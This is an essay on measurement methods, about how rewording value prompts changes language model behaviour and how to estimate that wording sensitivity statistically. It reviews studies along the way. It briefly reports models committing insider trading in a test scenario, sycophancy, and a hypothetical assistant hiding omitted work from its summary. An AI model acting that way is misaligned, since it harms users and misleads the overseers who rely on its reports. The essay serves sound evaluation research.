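Studies of prompt sensitivity tend to assume that rewording a prompt preserves its meaning. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), as its title suggests, makes this assumption when it changes the vocabulary of knowledge and reading tests. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) applies 26 types of paraphrase to the prompts for 120 tasks, because it holds that models should ideally be robust to them. The assumption is reasonable for most factual questions, since the answer is the same whether the question says Google "bought" or "acquired" YouTube. But when "You are honest" is reworded, the word that changes, "honest", is the whole content of the instruction.

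Researchers can ask judges to check that a rewording keeps the original meaning. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of what models choose to protect, used a language model to reword 285 scenarios. In one of them, rain starts to fall on an unframed watercolour and a spaniel in a waterproof coat. The researchers dropped any rewrite that either of two judges rejected, which left 262, and found no changes of meaning in the 50 they inspected themselves. This works well for scenarios because a judge can check that the painting, the dog and the rain are still there.

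It is less convincing for a single value word. In a small test by Bhagat and Hovy, annotators accepted 95% of synonym substitutions as paraphrases. Judges with a similar standard would probably accept "truthful" as a paraphrase of "honest" without thinking about Mary and Valentino.

If the two words do differ in meaning, a difference in behaviour may show that the model understands them. An experiment on people shows what this could look like. In *The power of moral words*, Capraro and Vanzo (2019) had 567 people decide whether they or another participant would get 50 cents. The instructions differed only in the verb that described the options. For example, some people chose between "steal" and "don't steal", and others between "boost" and "don't boost". The payoffs were identical, and everyone had correctly answered two questions about them. In the "steal" version, 29.5% gave up the money,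 compared with 5.0% in the "boost" version.

Capraro and Vanzo then had 221 other people rate how right or wrong each option was. The gap between the ratings of the two options predicted how many people had given up the money. The participants seem to have responded to what the verbs mean, so it would be strange to conclude that they misunderstood the choice. Much of the result depends on one word, though. "Steal" differed significantly from all five other verbs, but only two of the ten remaining pairs differed significantly from each other. The verbs also described the available actions, so the study changed the wording of the situation, and a value word in a system prompt may not work the same way.

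Current models can make fairly fine distinctions of meaning. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) compares models with lexicographers at deciding which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. It measures agreement with kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With finely divided senses, the best models agreed with the lexicographers at 0.551, while the lexicographers agreed with one another at 0.600. With broader senses there was no significant gap. This makes it plausible that a strong model would notice the difference between "honest" and "truthful", although distinguishing near-synonyms is a different task from distinguishing the senses of one word. The result also shows that experts often disagree about fine distinctions, so there may be no correct list of differences to compare the model with.

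It is much safer to assume that two wordings name the same value when they share the same value word. "You care about honesty" and "Honesty is something you care about" cover exactly the same cases. If a model behaved very differently under these two prompts, the difference would be harder to explain as a subtle understanding of English.

### Must one concept have one effect?

*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025), a study of how models compare the properties of things, states that logically equivalent phrasings would produce identical behaviour in a perfect world model. This makes sense for questions about which of two rivers is longer, because the rivers' lengths determine the answer. An instruction to act on a value differs from such questions in two ways.

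A value rarely determines a single reply. An honest assistant could tell a novelist's friend that the book isn't ready, or start with the good dialogue and then explain that the plot falls apart halfway through. A change in the prompt's wording could make one of these replies more common without making the assistant any more or less honest.

The other is that wording conveys more than a concept. Edmonds and Hirst describe "order" and "enjoin" as sharing the core idea of telling somebody to do something. The two verbs can still differ in the authority they give the speaker, in whether they carry a warning and in how urgent they make the action sound. Value prompts can carry at least four kinds of extra information:

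- **Emphasis.** "Above all, be honest" ranks honesty over politeness, while "be honest, kind and concise" puts it in a list.
- **Register.** "Keep it honest" is casual and might get a chattier reply than "Maintain honesty in all communications".
- **The kind of speaker.** "Thou shalt not bear false witness" sounds religious, and "avoid material misstatements" sounds like a lawyer or an auditor.
- **How strictly to comply.** "Try to be honest" leaves room for a white lie that "never deceive the user" rules out.

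A person would also pick up on these cues. An employee who reads "let's be honest with customers" in a friendly email might still tell a customer that a late order is "nearly there". They might not risk it if their contract made honesty a condition of employment. Their concept of honesty is the same in both cases, but they have a different idea of what their employer will tolerate.

The premise that a concept has the same effect in any wording has two readings. On the strict reading, it covers only prompts that work through the concept and nothing else. The premise is then close to true by definition, but a difference in behaviour shows only that something besides the concept had an influence, and that may have been only a hint about strictness. On the looser reading, the premise covers any prompt that successfully invokes the concept. A difference in behaviour would then show that one of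 the prompts failed to invoke honesty, but the premise is false on this reading, because even someone who understands honesty perfectly would respond to emphasis and strictness. A researcher who wants to conclude that a prompt failed to invoke honesty has to hold these other signals constant or show that they are too weak to explain the difference.

### Evidence that the effects differ

Testing the remaining premise, that the prompts change behaviour by different amounts, requires many runs of each prompt, a baseline with no value word, and a direct comparison between the two wordings. Suppose "honest" raises the rate of criticism by 12 points and "truthful" raises it by 8, each with a margin of error of 10. Only the increase for "honest" is clearly above zero, but the 4-point difference between the words could easily be chance, so these results don't show that the two words have different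 effects.

Two wordings need to be compared across several scenarios, because a difference found in only one might be peculiar to that scenario, even if it is repeated a thousand times. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* allows for this by treating related scenarios as a group, instead of as independent evidence, when calculating confidence intervals. The rest of the prompt also has to stay the same, or the difference could come from changing "You are" to "You value".

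Two wordings can also change behaviour in different ways and still produce the same average. For example, both might raise the rate of criticism to 60%, one by increasing criticism of weak plots and the other by increasing criticism of factual errors.

### When the wordings agree

If "honest", "truthful" and "sincere" all have the same effect on a model, they don't necessarily all invoke honesty. All three describe a nice person, so each might just make the model more agreeable. With any of the three words in its prompt, the model would then rate honesty highly on a questionnaire and reply warmly to users, but it might also praise every manuscript it was given, whatever the quality.

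In the dictator game, different concepts can easily lead to the same behaviour. When Zhang and colleagues told a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to be generous, it gave away 49.1% on average, close to the equal split one would expect from a prompt to be fair. They didn't test "fair", but the same result from that prompt wouldn't have shown that the model treats fairness and generosity as one value. The model gave 46.4% with no value word, so if it rarely gives more than half, there was little room for the two words to produce different amounts.

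Friedl and colleagues prove a related result about training. An agent that reports its beliefs and an agent that gives whatever answer a human evaluator would consider true can behave identically except on questions the evaluator gets wrong. Similarly, an honest assistant and an agreeable one may give the same reply to a good manuscript. A useful test needs situations where the two concepts imply different behaviour, together with discriminant evidence that the prompt does not change traits such as agreeableness.

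### Rival explanations of a wording effect

If "honest" and "truthful" do produce different behaviour, there are at least seven possible reasons. Each predicts something that the others don't.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Chance differences between runs | The gap shrinks towards zero as the number of runs grows. |
| The words cover different cases | Replies differ where the words come apart, as with a misleading truth, and match elsewhere. |
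| One word sounds stronger or stricter | Both words shift the same replies in the same direction, but one shifts them further. Telling the model exactly how strictly to comply closes the gap. |
| The words differ in tone | Replies differ in bluntness or formality even on tasks where honesty isn't at stake, such as converting a recipe to metric units. |
| One word suggests a particular kind of person | Other traits of that person appear too, such as piety or old-fashioned manners. The gap shrinks if the prompt states a rule instead of describing a person. |
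| One word matches the vocabulary of the test | The gap appears on questions that repeat the word and disappears when they use a different one. |
| The model is sensitive to surface form | Meaningless changes, such as a typo, cause gaps of a similar size with no consistent direction. |

The direction of a change in behaviour is often more informative than its size. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, had small models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They measured how often a model's judgement changed between prompts, and whether a prompt that emphasised contradiction made the model better at spotting contradictions. A researcher could do the same with value words by counting how many replies change, and how many change in the way we would expect from the word's meaning. Sensitivity to surface form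 could produce many changes, but it gives no reason to expect many that fit the word's meaning.

It also helps to add the same definition of honesty to both prompts. If the gap arose because the words cover different cases, most of it should disappear. A gap due to tone or to the kind of person the word suggests could remain, much as support for a "welfare program to help low-income families" was about as low as support for "welfare". More than one explanation may be true. If "honest" both rules out statements that are true but misleading and sounds blunter, the replies should differ slightly on every task and most when the assistant could mislead someone without saying anything false.

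## Measuring how much of a prompt's effect depends on its wording

Wording sensitivity is how much a model's behaviour typically varies across a stated set of wordings, after subtracting sampling noise. It is the square root of the wording variance, so for a rate of behaviour it is measured in percentage points. An 8-point gap between "honest" and "truthful" could be mostly noise if repeating one prompt moves the rate by 6 points, but it is large if every other phrasing gives a rate within a point of the others.

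Measured sensitivity depends on which set of wordings researchers include, so they have to state the set. A model could be sensitive to the wording of the value but not of the frame, or the reverse. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on using models to rate text, treats a paraphrase that adds a criterion as a different instrument. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, similarly excludes changes to the answer format or to how much the model reasons. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) is looser and counts a basic prompt and a step-by-step reasoning prompt as two samples from the same set.

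The stricter rule is awkward for value prompts. If "truthful" covers different cases from "honest", swapping the words changes the instruction, and part of the measured variation is the model correctly responding to that change. It therefore makes sense to estimate the variance for frames and for value words separately, and to expect only the frame variance to reflect purely surface differences in wording.

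### What goes into a single answer

Suppose an assistant edits a novel, skips two chapters and then summarises its changes. The score y is 1 if the summary discloses the omission and 0 if it doesn't. A simple model of the score is:

y_wsr = μ + W_w + S_s + I_ws + e_wsr

- μ is the average disclosure rate over all wordings and scenarios.
- W_w is how far wording w raises or lowers disclosure in general.
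- S_s is how far scenario s does so under every wording. Skipped chapters might be easier to admit to than a deleted file.
- I_ws is the interaction, or what a wording adds in one scenario in particular. "Truthful" might help with the skipped chapters and do nothing about the deleted file.
- e_wsr is the sampling noise on run r.

If these terms are independent, their variances add. When a researcher tests every wording in the same n_s scenarios, with n_r runs of each, the variance to expect between the wordings' average rates is:

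σ²_W + σ²_I / n_s + σ²_e / (n_s × n_r)

The scenario term drops out because a hard scenario lowers every wording's rate equally. Extra runs shrink only the last term, and extra scenarios shrink the last two. Neither changes σ²_W, the wording variance, and only averaging over several wordings reduces its influence on the estimated effect.

*Brittlebench* (2026), which tests how robust models are to altered prompts, divides the variation in correct answers into item difficulty, prompt sensitivity and run-to-run variability. Without repeated runs of each prompt, run-to-run variability is counted as prompt sensitivity, so *Brittlebench* treats its estimate of prompt sensitivity as an upper bound. Many studies of prompt sensitivity collect one answer per wording and have the same problem.

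### Why the wordings are a sample

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described what he called the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Suppose researchers time people reading 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and their statistics allow for differences between people but not between words. A significant result then applies only to those 40 words, but the researchers report it as a fact about nouns and verbs in general. Wolsiefer makes the same point about tests of implicit attitudes. If the analysis treats the stimuli as fixed, the results generalise to new participants only if the exact same stimuli are used again.

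The error can be large. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with no real effect and found that two common tests could, in extreme cases, give false positives at least ten times as often as intended. For a test with an intended false-positive rate of 5%, that would mean a false positive at least half the time.

*Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, by Wells and Windschitl, describes conflicting experiments on child witnesses. Some had found that jurors trust children less than adults, and others had found the reverse, but most had filmed only one child and one adult. When researchers instead used 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, credibility varied far more within each age group than between groups. A randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a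 randomly chosen adult. The studies that used one child and one adult therefore had an effective sample size of one, however many jurors they recruited.

A study that tests honesty with the single prompt "You are honest" samples only one wording. Wells and Windschitl stress that using a single example makes a result harder to interpret as well as harder to generalize, because the effect of the category can't be separated from the effect of whatever is peculiar to that example. Choosing the most typical example doesn't solve this, because an example that seems typical may be closer to the category's ideal than to its average, as they suggest Beethoven is for classical music. The word "honest" may be a similarly poor guide to how honesty prompts work in general.

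A developer who has already settled on "You are honest" for a product only needs to know what that sentence does, not whether the result generalises to other wordings. Wordings also aren't literally a random sample, because a researcher or a language model made them up. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, criticises advice on stimulus sampling for recommending dozens or hundreds of stimuli with little guidance on how to choose them. It recommends selecting stimuli that help establish why an effect occurs. For honesty prompts, that could mean including some blunt wordings and some gentle ones to check whether tone explains the result. Fifty near-identical paraphrases would give a precise estimate for only a narrow range of wordings, and Kishore warns that they can hide sensitivity.

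### Four wordings with 200 answers each

The following figures are invented. A researcher tests four wordings of an honesty prompt on the editing assistant and collects 200 answers for each.

| Prompt | Disclosure rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| No value prompt | 50% | |
| Wording A | 70% | +20 points |
| Wording B | 72% | +22 points |
| Wording C | 78% | +28 points |
| Wording D | 90% | +40 points |

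The mean effect is 27.5 points. The four rates differ from their average of 77.5% by −7.5, −5.5, 0.5 and 12.5 points. The squares of these differences add up to 243. Dividing by three (one less than the number of wordings) gives a variance of 81, so the standard deviation is 9.0 points.

Part of that spread is sampling noise. If the answers are independent, a rate p from n answers has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 3.0 points for p = 0.775 and n = 200. Four copies of the same prompt would give rates that vary by about that much. Subtracting the sampling variance from the observed variance leaves 81 − 9 = 72, so the standard deviation due to wording is √72, about 8.5 points.

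Most of this spread comes from wording D. Without it, the corrected figure would be below 3 points, and chance could easily explain the remaining differences. Four wordings are also too few to estimate the spread well. If results across wordings are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval around the 9.0-point estimate runs from about 5 to 34. Kishore's simulated example also uses four prompts, and its estimated between-prompt variance of 0.053 has an interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore recommends using six to ten wordings and having two experts check them.

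#### False precision from one wording

A researcher who had tried only wording A would report an effect of 20 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11 to 29. One who had tried only wording D would report 40 points, with an interval from 32 to 48. The intervals don't overlap, although both researchers calculated them correctly. Collecting 20,000 answers each for wording A and the baseline would narrow the first interval to within about a point of 20, but the average effect of the four wordings would still be 27.5 points.

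A researcher who tests all four wordings but pools the 800 answers as if they came from one prompt will understate the uncertainty. Pooling gives a disclosure rate of 77.5% with a margin of 3 points, whereas treating the wordings as a sample of four gives a margin of about 14 points. Messing found errors of this kind in real evaluations of safety and political ideology, where the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than ones that accounted for choices such as the prompt and the judge. In Messing's simulations, the usual confidence intervals contained the true value less often as the number of test items grew, because the intervals narrowed while the error from those choices stayed the same.

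#### What more scenarios change

If all 200 answers concern the skipped chapters, the 8.5 points describes wording sensitivity in that scenario alone.

Suppose instead that the 200 answers for each wording come from ten scenarios with 20 runs each, and that the interaction has a standard deviation of 15 points. The interaction then contributes 15²/10 = 22.5 to the observed variance of 81. Removing it along with the sampling noise leaves a variance of 49.5, or a wording standard deviation of about 7.0. With 200 scenarios and one run of each, the interaction would contribute only about 1. Both designs use 200 answers per wording, so adding scenarios is better than repeating runs, provided that some repeats remain to estimate the noise.

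Kishore reaches a similar conclusion about repeats using simulated ratings of 120 emails in which language learners ask a professor for more time. Five runs of the same prompt and model agreed with one another at about 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. But a single rating scored only 0.74 on a measure of how well the scores would carry over to other acceptable prompts and models. Running the same prompt five times raised this to 0.78, while using four prompts once each raised it to 0.84.

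### Four ways to report sensitivity

Researchers use several metrics for sensitivity to wording, and the same data can look stable on one and erratic on another. Each metric is misleading in a different way when nearly all answers are "no" (a floor effect) or "yes" (a ceiling effect).

| Metric | What it measures | In the example | Effect of a floor or ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Highest rate minus lowest | 20 points | Shrinks, since rates have no room to differ |
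| Coefficient of variation | Standard deviation divided by the mean effect | 0.33 | Can become huge when the mean effect is near zero |
| Modal agreement | How often wordings share the same most common answer | 100% | Looks perfect even if wordings push in different directions |
| Sign consistency | How often the effects have the same direction | 100% | At a floor, the only possible change is upwards |

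The range is easy to understand, but it depends on the two most extreme wordings and tends to grow as researchers try more. If results are normally distributed across wordings, the range averages about 2.1 standard deviations for four wordings and 3.3 for twelve. *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior* (Henselmans and Prinzhorn, 2025) reports ranges for how often models broke the law in an insider-trading scenario. Superficial rewording produced ranges of 70 to 88 percentage points in three models, including Llama 3.3 70B. Changing the company's name from Meridian Partners to Phoenix Asset Management raised Llama's rate from 43% to 88%. Claude and GPT models stayed near zero throughout. That is good news about their conduct in this scenario, but a stronger temptation might reveal sensitivity to wording that such low rates hide.

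The coefficient of variation can make trivial differences look large. If four prompts raise disclosure by 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 points, the coefficient is 0.68, twice the figure in the example, though the effects differ by at most 2.5 points. Dividing by the average rate instead of the average effect would give, in the example, 0.12 for disclosing the omission and 0.40 for concealing it, from the same answers.

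Modal agreement doesn't measure how strongly the model favours an answer. Two wordings with disclosure rates of 51% and 99% count as agreeing, while two with rates of 49% and 51% count as disagreeing. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses a stricter version, the proportion of items on which a model gives the same prediction under every template. The paper's own metric compares which combinations of input words influence the model. On that metric, no family among 50 open models was always the least sensitive.

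In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked models to rate how justifiable homosexuality is on a scale from 1 to 10. Four models always answered 10, the top of the scale, and this ceiling effect made the question look reliable overall. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer to 25 of 29 reworded prompts than it gave to the first prompt. Most of these changes were small, since the standard deviation of its answers was only 1.23 points. The first prompt's answer can't have been the most common one, so measuring agreement with the most common answer would have given a lower rate of change.

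Sign consistency is useful because a model's scores can change a lot between prompts without consistently rising or falling. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports both absolute differences between two prompts, which show how much the scores depend on the prompt, and signed differences, which show whether one prompt consistently raises them. But the sign is the same for a rise of 1 point as for a rise of 40, and it may reflect only noise when scores are near the top of the scale.

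The safest approach is to report the rate for each wording and to choose scenarios where the baseline is well away from 0% and 100%. Comparing odds can help when baselines still differ, because two equally strong prompts could appear to have very different effects in percentage points. Raising the disclosure rate from 50% to 70% multiplies the odds of disclosure by 2.33, and so does raising it from 90% to about 95.5%.

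### Large effects, and how much came from the scoring

Early research on prompt sensitivity tested tasks with correct answers. Oh and Demberg (2025) report in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that Webson and Pavlick found models could do better on a reasoning task when the instruction was irrelevant and the possible answers were "yes" and "no" than when the instruction was helpful and the answers were words such as "cat" and "dog". This suggested that the models weren't using the instructions as people would. Sclar and colleagues then varied only the formatting, such as separators and spacing, and found accuracy differences of up to 76 points. In a large study, Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) showed that paraphrasing the instructions could change both a model's accuracy and its rank among other models.

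Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that rigid scoring had caused much of this. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. For multiple-choice questions, the usual method compares the probabilities the model gives to the answer options, and for open questions it may look for particular strings of text. Either can mark a good answer wrong because it has an unexpected form. On a set of science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2, a small model, ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model judged whether each reply matched the correct answer, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. (They also report that the range fell to 17 points, which must be a mistake, since 12 results spread that widely would have a standard deviation above 3.)

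Human raters checked a sample of 50 questions from each benchmark. On 73% of them, the model was either right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12. That supports the argument that the older figures were inflated, but the choice of template still changed whether the model was right on the other 27%. On the hardest science benchmark, the template made no difference for only 52% of the questions.

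These results also depend on each question having a correct answer. A judge can recognise "Paris" and "the capital, Paris" as equivalent. But if one prompt produces a frank reply about a manuscript and another produces a tactful one, a judge that treats them as equivalent could hide the difference a researcher wants to study.

Judge models are also sensitive to wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two judge models two equivalent prompts, one beginning "You are an impartial judge" and the other asking for "a fair and unbiased evaluator", and ran each 20 times on ten questions. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under both prompts on eight of the ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on seven. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), changing the temperature shifted a judge's agreement with the reference scores by at most 0.6 points, while changing the structure of the prompt shifted it by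 over 5 points. The effect of prompt structure differed in size with another pairing of judge and tested model, and on hard questions it also changed direction.

Wording sometimes has little overall effect. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, the wording of the judge's prompt explained less than 0.5% of the variance on its own, while the choice of judge model explained 43.8%. The interaction between wording and judge explained another 12.4%, so wording did affect individual judges, but in different ways that partly cancelled out. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy under four prompts ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%.

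### Sensitivity in tests of values

Questionnaires about values have no answer key, so researchers need some other way to turn a model's output into an answer. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, compared three methods on 206 questions from the World Values Survey:

- **Option letter:** comparing the probabilities of "A", "B" and so on as the next token.
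- **Whole option:** comparing how probable the model finds each complete answer, such as "A. Strongly agree".
- **Written reply:** letting the model answer ten times and counting its choices.

Researchers varied the order and labels of the options and the prompt style, for instance by starting the model's answer with "Certainly! I would select option". All three scoring methods gave unstable results in mid-sized models and steadier ones in larger models. Scoring the whole option was the most stable on average. The choice of which token to read could matter more than any of these changes. Models treat "A" with and without a space before it as different tokens, and in some models reading the wrong one changed more than half of the answers.

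Shen and colleagues measured both the rate of changed answers and the distance between probability distributions. The distance also captures shifts that leave the top answer unchanged, such as a drop in an option's probability from 90% to 60%. They caution against choosing a method just because it is stable, since one that always gave every option equal probability would be stable but uninformative. The values they measured correlated weakly, usually at 0.1 to 0.3, with how the models rated actions in related scenarios.

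A model can answer consistently when a prompt is repeated but not when it is slightly altered. In *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave the 40-item PVQ to four small models ten times. Mistral-7B never changed an answer, while GLM4-9B changed its answer to every item at least once. But when the prompts were slightly altered, Mistral-7B matched its original answers only 20.5% of the time, barely more than the 17% expected from picking at random among six options. Both models were much steadier when choosing between two actions in a scenario, and Du and colleagues suspect that having fewer options is part of the reason.

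Nguyen and Ahmad came closest to measuring the sensitivity of a system prompt. They asked 12 models ten value questions under 30 system prompts, which combined three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions, such as an average human being or a typical person. These are all frame wordings, since none names a value. In 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, answers varied more across prompts and repeated runs than between models, so one answer to one prompt could not reliably show how a model differed from the rest. Tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on a map of national cultures, about the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1.

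Their estimate of prompt variation is probably too high for GPT-4o. They collected one answer per prompt at a temperature that leaves some randomness, so the answers already included noise, and then they added the noise from repeated runs. They were more careful with refusals, which they did not count as zero variation. Llama-3.1-8B refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts, so counting refusals that way would have made it look perfectly consistent on those questions.

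### Relabelling the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is an experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. Takemoto gave language models the same dilemmas and concluded that most shared some human preferences, such as saving humans over pets. When Oh and Demberg repeated the study with Llama 2 7B, a small model, and 50,000 scenarios, their results were virtually identical to Takemoto's. Replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" then reversed almost all of the model's apparent preferences.

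The model was mostly responding to the labels. When it gave a valid answer to the relabelled questions, it almost always chose "(B)". Its response to labels looked like moral preferences in the original scenarios because those were unbalanced. Sparing the pets was Case 1 in 6,278 scenarios and Case 2 in 2,039, so a model that always chose Case 1 would have spared the pets in about 75% of them.

Oh and Demberg then balanced the scenarios and tested more models. Changing the labels altered 53% of Llama 2 7B's answers and 20% of Llama 3.1 70B's. Across 16 versions of the prompt, the larger model gave the same answer throughout in only 12.6% of scenarios, although it fairly consistently chose to save more lives and to save humans over pets. Their standard for a robust model, that none of its answers change, is too strict because at their temperature of 0.6 some answers would change even if the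 prompt stayed the same. Requiring agreement across 16 versions makes a mismatch from sampling noise more likely. Noise is a poor explanation for a complete reversal, though. The changes also affected the situation and its answer format, and the prompts named no value for the model to follow.

### Newer models and repeated baselines

In mid-2026, participants in a five-day project at ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers, tested 14 models on honesty, attempts to persuade and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They used GPT-4o-mini to generate 26 variations of the user prompts, from typos and formatting to changes of tone and framing. They ran each variation four times and each original prompt 20 times, which gave them the repeated baseline that many of these studies lack.

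The researchers expected larger models to be less sensitive to rewording and deeper changes to have larger effects, but found no clear trend in either direction. The exception was that presenting a situation as hypothetical consistently increased sycophancy, especially in less capable models, though a few weak Llama models largely accounted for that pattern. In the sycophancy test, rewording the prompt changed almost every model's score more than repeating the original prompt did. The evidence was less clear for honesty and persuasion.

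The design could have missed moderate effects. Honesty and persuasion had only two original prompts each, so one variation yielded eight answers per model, and a rate based on eight answers can have a standard error of 18 percentage points. Many scores were also close to 0 or 1, which left little room for change in one direction. The participants varied only the users' messages and left system prompts, where most value prompts go, for future work.

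## How far rewording a value changes model behaviour

In experiments, rewording has changed model behaviour by as little as one or two percentage points and by as much as a reversal of the intended effect. The smallest changes come from rewording the frame around a value that the prompt also defines, and the largest from rewriting descriptions used to train a model rather than prompt it. The evidence on single adjectives, such as "generous" and "prosocial", comes from one small model.

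### Rewording the frame

Huang and colleagues ran the clearest test of frame wording. They gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3 two tasks based on Reddit scenarios. In one, the models selected the action that fits an assigned value. In the other, they answered as a person who holds that value. Five language models each revised the prompts, producing five versions per task.

Every version used the same name, definition and example behaviours for the value. Only the frame differed, and it varied quite a lot. One version is a brief instruction to impersonate a person who embodies the value. Another opens with "IMPORTANT", describes the value as fundamental to who the model is, and demands that the model think and feel accordingly.

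Accuracy was nearly the same across these frames, with a coefficient of variation of 1.8% for selecting an action and 1.7% for answering as a person. Accuracy in the selection task averaged 88.7%, so the standard deviation was about 1.6 percentage points. This is a small fraction of the accuracy but 14% of the 11.3% error rate.

Switching from one task to the other mattered more, at least for Gemini. Its accuracy was 3.9% lower on average, and 6.6% lower for achievement, when it had to answer as a person. Huang and colleagues call this "role-play resistance", meaning that a model can recognise a value but is less consistent when acting it out. Realistic impersonation could also lower accuracy, because people who prize achievement don't always take the most ambitious option. This explanation is less likely, though, because most of the prompts asked for the action that best fits the value.

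Ten models answered each of five versions of the 40-item PVQ ten times, and the same method gave a coefficient of variation of 9.3%, or a standard deviation of about 0.4 on a score of 4. No value prompt came before the questionnaire, so this figure describes the instability of the measurement, not of a value prompt. The versions also changed the answer scale. "Somewhat like me" is answer 4 in one version, while "somewhat aligned with my approach" is answer 3 in another. A model could therefore give different numbers under these two versions even if it treated the statement the same way, much as people with the same attitude answer "forbid" and "allow" questions differently.

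### Instructions that name no value

A prompt that names no value can also change how generous or cautious a model is. *Benevolent Dictators?* tested how eight models split $10 with another participant under eight system prompts. One was empty, three were short defaults such as "You are a helpful assistant", and four were the much longer prompts of the commercial assistants DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini. The study used ten handwritten, neutral versions of the user's question and ran each one ten times. The models were mostly small or mid-sized, including GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 70B.

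Most models tended to split the money equally regardless of the system prompt. The short defaults made little difference, except to Mixtral. DeepSeek's prompt made four models much more generous, and Grok's prompt did the same for three of them. Claude's prompt had no significant effect. Llama's result is unclear because the paper lists it both as becoming more generous and as not changing significantly.

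The long prompts differ in length, subject and rules, so the experiment can't show whether any particular phrase caused the extra generosity. If a long prompt about other things can increase giving, a paragraph that defines generosity might also increase it for reasons unrelated to the definition. A fair comparison between that paragraph and the single word "generous" would therefore include a paragraph of similar length that describes no value.

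Small changes to how the situation was worded also affected behaviour. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away far more when the currency was called "BTC" than when it was called "Bitcoin".

#### Telling an agent to do as it likes

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) studied agents, which are models that can take a series of actions, such as reading and writing files. The agents worked in folders modelled on public services, such as a hospital planning its ward cover. Their system prompts gave them no clear job, using sentences such as "Do what you want" and "You have no assigned task". To check whether the wording mattered, the researchers wrote two new versions of each sentence and tested them on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, running each version ten times in each of four folders.

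Each model kept its general habits across wordings. Llama wrote only generic text with no facts from the records. Qwen wrote few files, but those it wrote were consistent with the records. The wording had much more effect on how often the models produced anything. Llama wrote a file or set itself a task in 17 of 40 runs with "No task has been assigned to you" and in 32 of 40 with "There is currently no task for you to complete". The rate was higher with the second sentence in all four folders.

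Comparisons with the original sentences are harder to trust. In the folder about local government, Llama produced something in 8 of 15 runs (53%) with "Do what you want", and in 80% and 100% of runs with the two new versions. But when Kozachek and Srivastava later re-ran the original sentence, Llama produced something in all 15 runs. Chance would produce a gap that large about six times in a thousand for one model, but they re-ran ten models, so one such result is less surprising. A change in how the provider ran the model could also explain the gap.

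Repeating the prompt changed the rate as much as rewording it did. Researchers can reduce this problem by running all the wordings during the same period and in a mixed order. They also need more than ten runs of each wording. In the education folder, the share of Qwen's runs that stated a need for instructions was 60% with the original sentence, 0% with one new version and 100% with the other, but each new version had only ten runs.

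These sentences are about freedom and tasks rather than values, but they show that paraphrasing can change how often a small model does something without changing the kind of thing it does.

### Asking models to state their values

In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) asked models whether they would encourage, discourage or be neutral towards each of Schwartz's ten values when advising someone with a dilemma. GPT-4o-mini's answers were 92.27% consistent across versions of the prompt, so the researchers used a single version in the rest of the study.

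High consistency is easier to reach with only three possible answers. Suppose a model answers "encourage" 80% of the time, "neutral" 15% and "discourage" 5%. Two independent sets of answers in these proportions would agree about two-thirds of the time by chance. An overall consistency percentage also doesn't show whether the answers that changed only weakened, from "encourage" to "neutral", or reversed.

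Even if rewording a prompt leaves a model's stated values unchanged, it could still change the model's advice, because the two match only loosely. Rakshit and colleagues had GPT-4o write replies to people with dilemmas, and used other models to label the values in those replies. They then compared these labels with the values GPT-4o had stated, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The score was 0.45, compared with 0.30 for random labels. When GPT-4o had to reason in four steps before replying, the score fell to 0.42.

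### "Generous", "prosocial", "selfish" and "egoistic"

Zhang and colleagues changed the value word itself. In their dictator game, the system prompt for Llama-3.1-8B began "You are a generous decision maker", and they replaced "generous" with "selfish" or left it out. The model gave away 46.4% of the money with no adjective, 49.1% with "generous" and 22.1% with "selfish". "Selfish" lowered the share given away by nine times as much as "generous" raised it.

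Sampling noise doesn't explain these differences, because Zhang and colleagues used the model's next-token probabilities instead of collecting replies. They took the ten most probable tokens, kept those that were valid amounts, and averaged them, weighted by probability. This leaves out any valid amount outside the top ten. They also tested only one scenario, so the exact figures may not apply to other situations that call for generosity.

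They then tried replacing "generous" with "prosocial", "selfish" with "egoistic", and both words at once. They also changed the sum of money or the wording of the task in five further variations. In every case, the model gave more as a generous or prosocial decision maker than as a selfish or egoistic one.

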